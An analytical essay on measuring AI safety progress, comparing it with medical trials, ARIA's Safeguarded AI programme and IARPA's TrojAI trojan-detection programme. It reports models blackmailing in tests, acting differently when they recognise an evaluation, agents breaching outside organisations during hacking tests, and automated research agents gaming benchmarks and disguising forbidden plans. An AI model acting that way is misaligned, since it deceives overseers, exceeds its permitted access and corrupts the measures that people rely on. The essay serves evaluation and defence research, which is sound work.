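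So the 2024 result doesn't apply to every safety benchmark, and funders will have to check each one. Even a zero correlation with capability rules out only one fault, because the benchmark could still be unrelated to harm.

### Failure rates and models that recognise a test

Researchers can report how often a model does a particular bad thing, rather than its benchmark score. In the blackmail tests, for example, Mistral Large blackmailed or leaked in 85% of 100 decisions, compared with 1% for OpenAI's o3-mini. A failure rate is easier to interpret than a score because it measures an act that would matter in real life. But it only predicts real conduct if the model behaves the same way outside the test.

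Models can often tell when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. Given one random transcript of each kind, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, would rate the test as more test-like about 89% of the time and the weakest models about 76%, compared with 50% for guessing. Among the commercial models, the newest in each family did best.

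Models also say, without being asked, that they suspect they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 system card (the report a developer publishes about a new model) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic described the rate as "significantly higher than in prior models". Counting remarks misses some cases, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic called evaluation awareness significant and "not always verbalized". According to *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, evidence from inside the model suggested that in about 29% of audit transcripts it had considered whether it was in a test.

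*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that internal activity differed between test prompts and real ones in all six models studied. This does not show that the models act on the difference. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open-weight models, warns that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

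There is some direct evidence that models behave differently when they are aware of being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. The model acted covertly more often when the experimenters suppressed its reasoning about being in a test, and less often when they added such reasoning. If this is typical, tests underestimate how often models fail in real use.

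*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), however, reports that Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models (which write out intermediate steps before answering) behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. The two findings may be compatible, since a model saying it is being tested isn't the same as an experiment that adds or removes that belief. But nobody yet knows how much to correct a failure rate for the model's awareness of being tested. The same paper reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developers intend) because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

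AI models can behave differently when they are tested, and medicine has a mild version of this problem. Some people's blood pressure rises in a doctor's office, so doctors send them home with a monitor. AI researchers have tried something similar by taking a real conversation, deleting the assistant's last reply and having the model under test write a new one. Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model remained even after they replaced the last nine messages, and that these traces affected how test-like the conversation looked. Researchers who can see a model's internals have another option. In a 2025 experiment, Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. This is promising, although outsiders can't do it with most frontier models.

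### How many clean runs would show that a failure is rare?

Suppose that evaluation awareness weren't a problem and a model passed every test. This would still leave the question of how rare its failures are. If a model fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that a clean record can't rule out with 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

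(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

A hundred runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 3%. To show a rate below one in a million, researchers need about three million runs without a failure. A single failure in those runs would raise the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1.6 in a million.

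A system with a failure rate of one in a million would still fail about ten times a day if it carried out ten million tasks a day. That would be acceptable if the failures were rude replies but terrible if they were attacks on a power grid.

Showing that a new safety method halves a rare failure rate is even harder. By the formula used for the stillbirth trial, at the same 5% significance and 90% power, detecting a fall from one in a million to one in two million would take about 63 million runs per group, compared with 4,450 women.

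The runs also have to resemble real use. Three million runs of the same scenario would show that the model is safe in that scenario but almost nothing about others. Each extra run of a similar scenario adds less information, a bit like each extra woman from the same clinic. The calculation assumes that the runs are a random sample of the inputs the model will receive, but people who want to misuse it will search for inputs that make it fail.

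### Counts of real incidents

Real incidents come closest to a clinical endpoint, because the harm has happened or nearly happened. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident, according to Reuters.

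These cases are important evidence, but they are difficult to count. The Hugging Face attack could count as one incident or 700, and Anthropic's first disclosure could count as one faulty testing setup, three breached organisations or at least 15 affected systems. A funder would have to choose a unit of counting before the programme began, or each side could later choose the one that suited it.

It would also have to decide whether to count the cases, since the agents broke in during safety tests. METR thought the agents in the Hugging Face attack were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them. The incidents show that the companies failed to contain their tests, but they are weaker evidence of what happens when ordinary customers use the models.

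Even with an agreed definition of an incident, the number of incidents could rise while each agent became safer, because companies run more agents every year. Better monitoring also uncovers more incidents, so a successful safety programme might increase the recorded count. Developers learn about most incidents first and have commercial reasons not to publicise them. Stillbirth records are incomplete too, but usually not for commercial reasons.

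Such incidents are also too rare to measure progress, at least for now. Suppose about five happen a year, independently of one another. Even if nothing improved, about one year in eight would have two or fewer, so a funder who saw the count halve couldn't tell success from luck. In Utero had the same problem, because a study of 1,000 pregnancies would include only about seven stillbirths.

Incidents can still show that a surrogate has failed, as the deaths in CAST did. One serious break-in by a model that had passed its safety tests would be strong evidence against those tests, though a year without break-ins would be only weak evidence for them.

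### Expert estimates of risk

For harms that have never happened, such as a loss of control over AI, the remaining option is to ask people who have thought about them. This measures what experts believe, and they disagree a lot. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) describes a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median among superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events, was 0.38%.

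In medicine, researchers could eventually find out which group was right, but that isn't possible with forecasts of extinction. Nobody would be left to check them if it happened, and if it doesn't happen, both 3% and 0.38% will look reasonable. Forecasters do get feedback on short-term questions, such as whether an AI agent will break into an outside system next year, but accuracy on those questions may not carry over to extinction risk.

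Expert estimates of risk are also too coarse to show whether a programme worked. If a $50 million programme reduced the risk by a hundredth of its current level, an expert's estimate would fall from 3% to 2.97%, a change no survey could detect. Experts may also differ on which harms count. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) found that more than 80% of research collaborations stay within either AI safety or AI ethics, two communities that prioritise different harms. Expert estimates are probably more useful for choosing a programme's goal than for deciding whether it succeeded.

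### What is easier with AI models than with patients

AI researchers do have an advantage over medical researchers because they can copy a model, reset it and run it again. They can train one copy with a new safety method, leave another unchanged and give both the same million prompts. For the behaviour tested, this gives almost exactly the comparison that a randomised trial can only approximate.

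It also makes the three million runs more manageable. If each run took a minute, a thousand copies could finish them in about 50 hours. If each took an hour and cost $4, the total would be $12 million, which is a lot but well within the budget of a programme like In Utero. Writing enough realistic and varied scenarios would probably be harder than paying for the computing.

The fullest demonstration so far is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, two of whom are at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme. They used AI agents as researchers to reduce ten kinds of failure in other models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), jailbreaks and privacy violations. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and the models they tried to fix were small open-weight ones with about two to seven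 billion parameters.

For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one computer chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the distance to a perfect result that the method had covered:

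share of gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (1 − original score)

A method that raised a benchmark score from 0.4 to 0.7 would close half the gap to 1. The agents' target was the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so they had to improve on all of them. The evaluators also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

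The agents improved the scores for all ten failures, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic. More importantly, the best method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a sequestered test set, meaning a further benchmark hidden from the agents. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and mostly held up in simulated conversations that an auditing tool called Petri ran and scored.

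Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best methods beat the best human ideas on all seven failures for which the humans had proposed any. The setup favored the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts. Anthropic doesn't treat the result as a direct comparison.

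The study supports directed programmes in one respect. The target, the hidden test and the rules for rejection were all fixed in advance, so the agents could try hundreds of methods in days and get a result for each. No programme on stillbirth could work that way. However, when the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. A funder that judged its teams on one number could run into a similar problem.

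The agents also sometimes exploited the measure, as people or systems under pressure do. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In others, it wrote training data that imitated the benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating. However, the monitor that looked for cheating was also Claude Opus 4.8, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

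The results are less certain to apply to frontier models. In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This is weaker evidence than the hidden tests because the agent was optimising its results on Petri audits, and the reported result also came from Petri. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the change from "reliably" to "well-characterized" is a fair correction.

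This speed depends on having something to measure. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, which leaves the agents with nothing to optimise. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) adds that a lot of alignment research involves judgements that are difficult to check, so automated researchers could produce convincing work with errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Being able to rerun experiments easily helps a great deal when researchers already know what failure looks like. TrojAI, a US government programme, avoided the problem by planting faults and scoring teams on finding them, but this method works only for failures that someone has already thought of.

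## What happens to a programme when AI models improve faster than planned?

AI models can improve so much during a directed programme that its plan stops making sense. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public body that funds ambitious research roughly as DARPA does, had this problem with its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. Within about eight months, ARIA cancelled an £18 million award, dropped a funding round, changed the programme's director and rewrote its goals.

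### The 2024 plan

David Dalrymple, the first programme director, published his plan early in 2024. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, objected to relying on tests, because a model that passes a finite list of questions may still fail on one that nobody asked. He wanted a guarantee that covers every situation the system might plausibly meet:

for every starting condition C in a set I, P(harm given C) ≤ p

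The set I contains all the conditions that could plausibly hold when people use the system, and p is a small limit that they agree on in advance. One of Dalrymple's examples sets the limit at one in 10,000 and counts only harm that would not have happened if the AI had done nothing. Testers could support that limit with about 30,000 runs without such harm, but only for conditions like those they tried, whereas a proof can cover infinitely many conditions at once.

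Dalrymple called the system that would require such proofs a "gatekeeper". Suppose someone wants an AI system to balance an electricity grid. Engineers, with help from AI models, would first write a mathematical model of the grid, including their uncertainty about demand and equipment failures. They would then write a specification, a precise statement of which outcomes count as unsafe. Next, they would adapt a frontier model into a controller for the grid and use AI to search for a proof that the controller meets the specification. A small program, simple enough for people to verify, would check the proof, and the engineers would switch on the controller only if the proof passed.

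This could work even with an AI system that nobody trusts, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Similarly, finding the two large prime numbers that produced a given product is hard, but multiplying them to check is easy.

The guarantee depends on the model of the grid, however, and doesn't cover any kind of failure that the engineers leave out. Dalrymple therefore wanted people to audit the models, and wanted software to monitor the real grid for signs that it was behaving differently. He also suggested a simple backup controller that would take over whenever the software couldn't show in time that the main controller's proposed action was safe.

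Dalrymple divided the programme into three technical areas. Scaffolding teams would build the mathematical languages, the proof checker and the interfaces. Machine Learning teams would train AI systems to use these tools, and show in simulation that a provably safe controller could also outperform an ordinary one. Applications teams would persuade an organisation to use such a system in practice. By the end of the programme, he wanted a demonstration in at least one narrow field, such as electricity or clinical trials, where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds.

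The demonstration was also supposed to change how governments and AI companies behave. Dalrymple argued that rivals might agree to use the most powerful AI only inside such systems if they believed that making it safe this way would take less than 15 years and deliver more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI along the way. In a later edition of the thesis, he guessed that people currently expected 30 years and 3%, and that a successful programme would move them to 13 years and 6%. In his simplified model, that shift would take the rivals from a deadlock, where nobody gains by agreeing, to a "stag hunt", where each does best by joining if the others do too.

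This is a lot to expect of one demonstration in one industry. Dalrymple's list of things he was still trying to figure out included whether strong enough teams would come to the UK for the machine-learning work, but not the pace of AI progress.

### Cancelling the machine-learning award

ARIA planned to give the £18 million for Machine Learning to a single UK non-profit, probably a new one. It barred for-profit companies and universities from hosting the work directly because it didn't expect them to meet its standards of governance and security. It was worried about misuse, since a method that makes AI reliably meet any specification would also work for a harmful specification.

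ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for proposals from April, offered a total of £1 million to up to five teams, who would spend three and a half months writing full plans. ARIA warned that "we may choose to fund zero teams" if none inspired enough confidence. The main competition opened on 25 June, with a deadline of 1 October and work due to run from early 2026 to the end of 2027. Applicants could use up to ten pages for technical answers and up to 40 for answers about the organisation, and they had to find at least £3.6 million from other funders.

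By this point ARIA was already worried about the pace of AI. It asked applicants how they would use increasingly automated AI research, and told them to measure how well off-the-shelf tools did on each objective before they started. Applicants also had to predict how their results would develop over two years, assuming that general progress in AI did not slow down. These requirements make sense, because a team adds little if the next general-purpose model can match its results.

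ARIA then cancelled the competition. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview dated 28 November, Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he had expected. He had told two colleagues that ARIA would more likely than not fund no one in the main round, because a dedicated team now seemed much less valuable. He explained that "we now expect many of these capabilities to come online soon by default." ARIA's chief technology officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple admitted that he hadn't thought of that option. The chief executive agreed to it during a call.

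Dalrymple said this happened close to the application deadline. Unless ARIA had extended the deadline, the decision came before 1 October, about two months before the interview. By then, ARIA had committed at most £1 million to the planning teams, under 2% of the programme's budget. Applicants also lost the time they had put into proposals of up to 50 pages.

A go/no-go milestone would not have caught this problem, because a machine-learning team could have met every milestone while frontier models learned to do the same things. ARIA stopped because the work had lost its value, and it relied on the director's judgement to recognise this.

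The cancellation also left the software teams without their main intended user, the machine-learning organisation. That organisation was due to approve the requirements for the programme's software in May 2026 and take over its maintenance in 2027, so the teams also lost the body that would look after their code when the programme ended.

### A new director and a new goal

ARIA next dropped the second phase of Applications, which would have funded safeguarded AI in cyber-physical systems, where software controls physical equipment. ARIA explained on the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, that AI had advanced faster than expected, "falsifying the hypothesis" that developers might keep high-risk dual-use AI (AI with both harmless and harmful uses) out of general circulation.

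The Applications teams had aimed to show a much less risky way of deploying AI than letting anyone send requests to a general-purpose model. That would reduce the danger a lot if the most dangerous capabilities were available only in the safer form. If people can get them elsewhere, a well-guarded grid controller still helps the grid but does little to prevent misuse. "Falsifying" is a strong word, though, because the hypothesis is about what companies will do, and they can tighten access again.

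Teams already working on Applications continued to the end of their contracts. One of them, led by the start-up HASH, had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how those chains operate, and it was working with industrial partners on tools. ARIA said it was considering extensions for a few teams that had made exceptional progress.

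Dalrymple then stepped down as director and became a technical adviser. His successor, Nora Ammann, had been the programme's technical specialist since before it began, and ARIA said that the contracts for the programme's tools would not change, so the handover looks smoother than a usual change of director. Dalrymple's views had also changed. The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, a podcast interview from July 2026, introduces him as someone who had been "the most formal-verification of the formal-verification guys" and has since turned to a quite different approach to making AI safe. A programme built around one person's theory is vulnerable if that person changes their mind, although ARIA kept the part of the theory it still found useful.

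In *Safeguarded AI*, a rewritten thesis from May 2026, Ammann gave two reasons for the new direction. AI had progressed faster than expected, and "timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely." ARIA had moved the £18 million to the tools, which fleets of AI agents will use to produce software and designs with machine-checked proofs. The programme still ends in 2027 but now has two technical areas, Tooling and Applications, and Applications starts with cybersecurity.

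The earlier work continues in Tooling. ARIA lists 22 theory projects, mostly at universities, that are developing mathematical ways to describe uncertain systems. Ammann compares the ambition to the relational model of 1970, the theory behind most modern databases. She also wants the software to store proofs next to the models they concern and to let many AI agents search for proofs at once.

The case for starting with cybersecurity rests partly on an earlier DARPA programme, HACMS, which built software with mathematical proofs that it behaved as specified. Its components held up when experts attacked them on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. Writing such proofs by hand takes much more effort as programs grow, and Ammann expects AI agents to reduce that effort. She cites Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilding a 16,000-line scientific toolkit, which would have taken people an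 estimated two to 17 weeks. This is impressive but indirect evidence, because rebuilding software is a different task from proving it correct.

Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, became ARIA's chief executive around the same time. It is unclear whether she influenced the choice. Dalrymple was already proposing a formally verified firewall in the November interview, before she started. He preferred software partly because researchers get feedback much faster on software than on physical infrastructure.

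The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that governments and companies shut down websites on 22 October 2026 after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. The shutdowns show that the danger is real, which supports ARIA's choice of field. They are much weaker evidence for ARIA's method, because proving a new firewall correct is far easier than proving a large existing language correct.

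### How fast the models were moving

Dalrymple and Ammann both pointed to METR's measurements when explaining the change of plan. METR gives AI models tasks, mostly in software, that take skilled people a known length of time. It then estimates each model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model has a 50% chance of completing.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model in METR's original paper of March 2025, had a time horizon of about an hour. ARIA opened the first phase of its competition two weeks after that paper. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a time horizon of 214 minutes. In March 2026 METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated its time horizon at at least 16 hours.

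The growth rate depends a lot on which years it includes. *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR's January 2026 update, gives three figures for the horizon's doubling time. The last column below shows how much the horizon would grow over a three-year programme at each rate, using growth = 2^(1,095 ÷ doubling time in days).

| Period | Doubling time | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | about 50 times |
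| Since 2023 | 131 days | about 330 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | about 5,000 times |

If a director planned around the long-run trend and progress followed the recent one, the plan would be off by a factor of about 100 by the end of the programme. This helps explain why a plan from early 2024 went out of date. But the 5,000 figure is also a poor basis for planning, because METR has few tasks long enough to test the strongest models and considers its estimates above 16 hours unreliable. In March 2026 it also corrected an assumption in its method, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. Later estimates of the doubling time are mostly around four months.

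A model that finishes half of METR's eight-hour programming tasks may still be poor at describing a power grid mathematically, and a 50% success rate is a very low standard for a grid controller. METR's trend was a good reason to doubt ARIA's plan, but ARIA couldn't tell from it which parts of the machine-learning work had become unnecessary.

Epoch AI, a research group, combines scores from many benchmarks into one Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led with 125.8 in March 2023, o1 with 142.3 in December 2024, GPT-5 with 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra with 167 in September 2026. The leading model therefore changed at least three times in 42 months, or about once every 14 months, and almost certainly more often, since companies released many models between those dates. If a three-year programme tuned its methods to the best model of its first year, that model would probably be overtaken at least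 twice before the programme ended.

A safety method may remain useful when a new model takes the lead. The training methods that Chen and colleagues' AI agents found, for example, carried over to larger models. But researchers can't assume a method will carry over, so they have to keep paying to test whether it does.

### Moving targets in medicine

Pregnancy is a stable target, but many infectious diseases are not, because viruses and bacteria evolve. A treatment that works one year may fail the next. The antibody drugs for COVID-19, for example, attached to the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells, and each stopped working when that protein changed enough. The FDA authorised them quickly during the pandemic, then ended their use as resistant variants spread.

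| Antibody drug | FDA authorised it | FDA ended its use across the US | Time in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bamlanivimab (alone) | November 2020 | April 2021 | 5 months |
| Casirivimab with imdevimab | November 2020 | January 2022 | 14 months |
| Sotrovimab | May 2021 | April 2022 | 10 months |
| Tixagevimab with cilgavimab | December 2021 | January 2023 | 14 months |
| Bebtelovimab | February 2022 | November 2022 | 10 months |

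By the end of January 2023 the United States had no authorised antibody that targeted the COVID-19 virus, and the FDA didn't authorise another until March 2024. So some medical targets move about as fast as the top of Epoch's index. COVID-19 was an extreme case, because a new virus was spreading through billions of people. Most diseases that philanthropies work on change far more slowly. Health research has stable targets for problems like stillbirth, though not for pandemics.

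The two kinds of target differ more in what researchers can predict. In January 2021, Tyler Starr and colleagues at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Research Center published a map of the single mutations in the key part of the spike protein that would let the virus escape several of these antibodies. Drug developers could see from it which changes would defeat a drug, but not when those changes would arrive or in what combination. The Omicron variant appeared in November 2021 with more than 30 changes to the spike protein. In AI, researchers can roughly predict from the broad trend when models will become more capable, but nobody has a comparable map of the changes that would defeat a given safety method.

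Medicine also has a procedure for updating vaccines as viruses change. Twice a year the World Health Organization recommends which strains flu vaccines should contain, and manufacturers update them without a new trial of whether they prevent illness. In August 2022 the FDA similarly authorised COVID-19 boosters matched to recent Omicron variants, relying largely on antibody levels and on earlier trials of the original vaccine. This works because earlier research had linked antibody levels to protection well enough to use them as a surrogate for it. AI safety researchers can rerun their tests on a new model much faster than anyone can reformulate a vaccine, but they have no surrogate with comparable evidence behind it.

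Better AI models can also do the researchers' work, and they made ARIA's machine-learning organisation seem unnecessary. New virus variants made the antibodies fail but did none of the researchers' work. The closest parallel in health is a background improvement, such as the worldwide fall in stillbirths, which is too slow to overtake a three-year programme.

### A failed plan or good management?

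It is fair to call Safeguarded AI a failed plan. About 30% of its budget was for work that, before the winner could start, ARIA decided it no longer needed. ARIA also gave up the demonstration in physical infrastructure as the programme's main goal. The plan lost the international agreement that was supposed to let one successful demonstration reduce the risk from AI everywhere, and faster progress doesn't fully explain that loss. ARIA now hopes to make society more resilient to AI-related threats, which is a worthwhile but much smaller goal.

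The pivot could equally count as a success for ARIA's management, since the agency stopped before it had spent any of the £18 million and put the money into work it thought would benefit from better models. Ordinary grants for the same research would probably have run to the end of 2027. The US programme TrojAI also had to adapt by moving its tests to language models. A funder that expects its plans to go out of date needs to be able to change them without losing much money, as ARIA could.

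The more accurate Dalrymple's forecast was, the stronger the case seems that the cancellation was good management. He said that many of the needed capabilities would arrive by default. ARIA could check this cheaply by asking the planning teams it funded for the measurements they made of off-the-shelf tools for their applications, then running the newest models on the same objectives in 2027. If ordinary AI models can write sound mathematical models of a grid and find the proofs, ARIA saved £18 million. If they have become good at proofs about software but not at describing physical systems, ARIA gave up the part of the programme that nobody else was going to do.

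METR's paper appeared just before the first phase opened, and it already showed that the length of tasks models could complete was doubling about every seven months. A director who took it seriously might have delayed a competition for an organisation that wouldn't start work until 2026. But one paper is weak evidence for cancelling a programme's central award, and Dalrymple based his decision on four or five successive models. ARIA's internal forecasts from early 2025 would show whether the agency noticed the problem promptly or was slow to act on what it knew.

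Outsiders will also find the new goals harder to judge than the old ones. The goal in the 2024 thesis was a system that beat existing operations in a field worth billions of pounds. Ammann defines success, in the narrow sense, as "credible proof points" by the end of the programme, which is much more open to interpretation. She has good reasons to keep the targets flexible, since the thesis commits the programme to updating what counts as ambitious, but flexible targets can also be changed to fit whatever the programme achieves.

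ARIA's latest funding call, which closed on 1 July 2026, offers a partial remedy. Some teams will build and verify security-critical software, and others will attack it. If ARIA decides before the attacks which systems are included and what counts as a break-in, the results will be hard to reinterpret.

The new plan could fail for the same reason as the old one, because AI companies may build their own verification tools, just as they built the capabilities that ARIA had meant to pay for. Dalrymple expects the companies to use ARIA's open-source tools instead, because a proof checker gives their models feedback that is much harder to cheat than ordinary tests. ARIA will have moved the money well if developers outside the programme rely on the tools in 2027, but if they have all built their own, it will have misjudged what the market would provide for a second time.

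## What did an AI security programme with fixed test scores deliver?

TrojAI, an American programme, left much less room to argue about whether it succeeded than ARIA's new goal leaves for Safeguarded AI. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, paid teams to detect hidden malicious behaviour in AI models. A separate group of testers scored the detectors on models that the teams had never seen.

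TrojAI is the AI programme most like a health programme with a clinical endpoint. The testers had built the models, so they knew which ones contained trojans and could mark every answer a detector gave right or wrong. However, some detectors with excellent scores did badly on models only slightly different from those in the test.

### What the teams had to find

A trojan is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model. The model works normally until its input contains a particular trigger, and then it does what the attacker wants. IARPA's *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI)*, a web page from 2020, gives the example of software that recognises road signs but mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign if there is a yellow square on it. Ordinary testing would probably miss this, since few testers would think to try that trigger.

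IARPA announced the programme in February 2019 and started it in 2020. In 2022 it added a second phase covering more kinds of AI, and asked teams to remove trojans as well as detect them. The main contractors were the chip designer ARM, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International. In a fact sheet, IARPA (2024) promised software that could "quickly, accurately, and robustly detect Trojans in AIs before they are deployed".

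The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main kinds of detector. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is quick but worked less well as models grew. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to reconstruct the input that sets off the trojan. It needs much more computing but was arguably the most successful approach, especially in later rounds with larger models.

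### How the testers kept the test hidden

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, led the testing with Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories. They organised the programme into more than two dozen rounds, each on one task, such as classifying images. They built 19,264 models for these rounds, about half with trojans.

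For most rounds the testers divided the models into three sets. They published a training set so that teams could develop their detectors. They kept a test set on NIST's computers for the official scores and a holdout set to check those scores.

Each team packed its detector into a container, a single file that holds a program and everything it needs to run, and sent it to NIST. NIST ran the container on its own machines with no internet connection and posted the score on a public leaderboard. This prevented cheating. It also kept researchers from examining difficult test models by hand, which mattered because IARPA wanted detectors that worked without help. The drawback was extra engineering, because research code often needs its author nearby to fix it.

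A hidden test can still leak information through its scores. Teams could submit a new detector roughly every 12 hours, so they could keep making small changes until the score rose, without making the detector better in general. The testers looked for this in the image round of February 2021. Several teams' detectors did better on the published models than on the hidden ones, but not noticeably better on the test set than on the holdout. These teams had fitted their detectors too closely to the published models, but repeated submissions hadn't led them to do the same with the test set. This is good evidence that the hidden test worked, although it comes from only one round.

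The number of models varied a lot between rounds, as these six examples show:

| Round | Task | Published training models | Hidden test models |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Classifying images | 1,000 | 100 |
| March 2021 | Judging whether a text is positive or negative | 1,656 | 504 |
| August 2022 | Finding objects in images | 144 | 144 |
| August 2023 | Answering questions about a text | 120 | 240 |
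| April 2024 | General language models | 12 | 12 |
| October 2024 | Language models that follow instructions | 11 | 136 |

The testers cut the training sets partly to encourage detectors that could work with few examples. Another reason was the time and effort needed to make the models. Even the simpler image models took five to ten hours each on a powerful chip, and large language models were much harder to make.

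### Choosing the score

The testers changed their main measure partway through the programme. At first they used cross-entropy. For each model, a detector gave the probability that the model had a trojan, and the testers calculated

score = −ln(probability given to the correct answer)

and averaged it over all the models, so a lower score was better. A detector that always answered 50% scored 0.69, and in the earlier rounds the target was half of that, 0.345.

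Cross-entropy was a poor measure of trojan detection. If a detector always gave the correct answer a probability of 60%, choosing its more likely answer would classify every model correctly, but the detector would score 0.51 and miss the target. Cross-entropy also penalises confident mistakes heavily. The penalty is 2.3 for giving the wrong answer a probability of 90%, and infinite for giving it 100%. Teams learned to avoid extreme probabilities and spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities, which improved their scores without finding any more trojans.

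The testers therefore switched to ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of trojaned models a detector catches against the share of clean ones it wrongly flags, at every possible cutoff. The area under it is the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen trojaned model higher than a randomly chosen clean one.

For example, suppose a detector rates two trojaned models 0.9 and 0.4, and two clean models 0.6 and 0.1. Of the four ways to pair a trojaned model with a clean one, the trojaned model has the higher rating in three and the lower rating only when 0.4 is paired with 0.6, so the ROC-AUC is 3/4, or 0.75. A detector that always rates trojaned models above clean ones scores 1.0, and one that guesses scores about 0.5. Ties count as half, so a detector that gives every model the same rating also scores 0.5. ROC-AUC is therefore less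 misleading than plain accuracy, which would be very high for a pre-eclampsia test that reported every woman as healthy.

The choice of measure could also change which team looked better. In the February 2021 round, only two teams had detectors that met the testers' standard for further analysis. The team from Perspecta, Purdue and Rutgers did better on the old measure, cross-entropy, averaging 0.326 against 0.368 for SRI's team (lower is better). SRI's team did better on the new measure, ROC-AUC, averaging 0.912 against 0.902. The gaps are small and the averages cover only each team's better detectors, but a funder who had to drop the lower-scoring team would have dropped a different one depending on the measure.

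ROC-AUC also doesn't provide the cutoff that someone checking a single model needs to decide whether to reject it, and it doesn't reflect how rare trojans are in practice. Suppose a detector catches 90% of trojaned models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones, which is consistent with a ROC-AUC of 0.9. If half of the models had trojans, as in TrojAI overall, nine out of ten alarms would be correct. If only one model in a thousand had a trojan, fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be correct.

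### Good scores and narrow detectors

Many of the detectors did well on the testers' task. Scores of about 0.9 on images were strong for early 2021, when research on trojans was still new. The teams solved some rounds so quickly that the testers later left those rounds out of their analysis of what makes trojans hard to find.

However, detectors often worked only on the round they were built for. Three rounds, held within six months in August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021, were about classifying images. The testers ran detectors from each of these rounds on the models from the other two. ARM's team, which worked with the University of California, San Diego, did well on the December models but poorly on those from August and February. SRI's February detectors did well on their own round and poorly on the earlier ones.

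The team from Perspecta, Purdue and Rutgers made more progress. Its February detectors also did well on the August models and reasonably on the December ones. Reese and colleagues rightly present this as a success for the programme, but it also shows why the official score needed a second test. Neither cross-entropy nor ROC-AUC on one round's models could have shown which team's detector would keep working on later models.

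Changes in the kind of AI caused more trouble. Methods that worked on images often failed on text, and adapting them took a lot of work. Even within one task, detectors were sensitive to details such as how long a model had trained and how accurate it was. For the February 2021 round, the testers estimated that the settings they could vary allowed about 900 million different models, of which they had analysed around 300.

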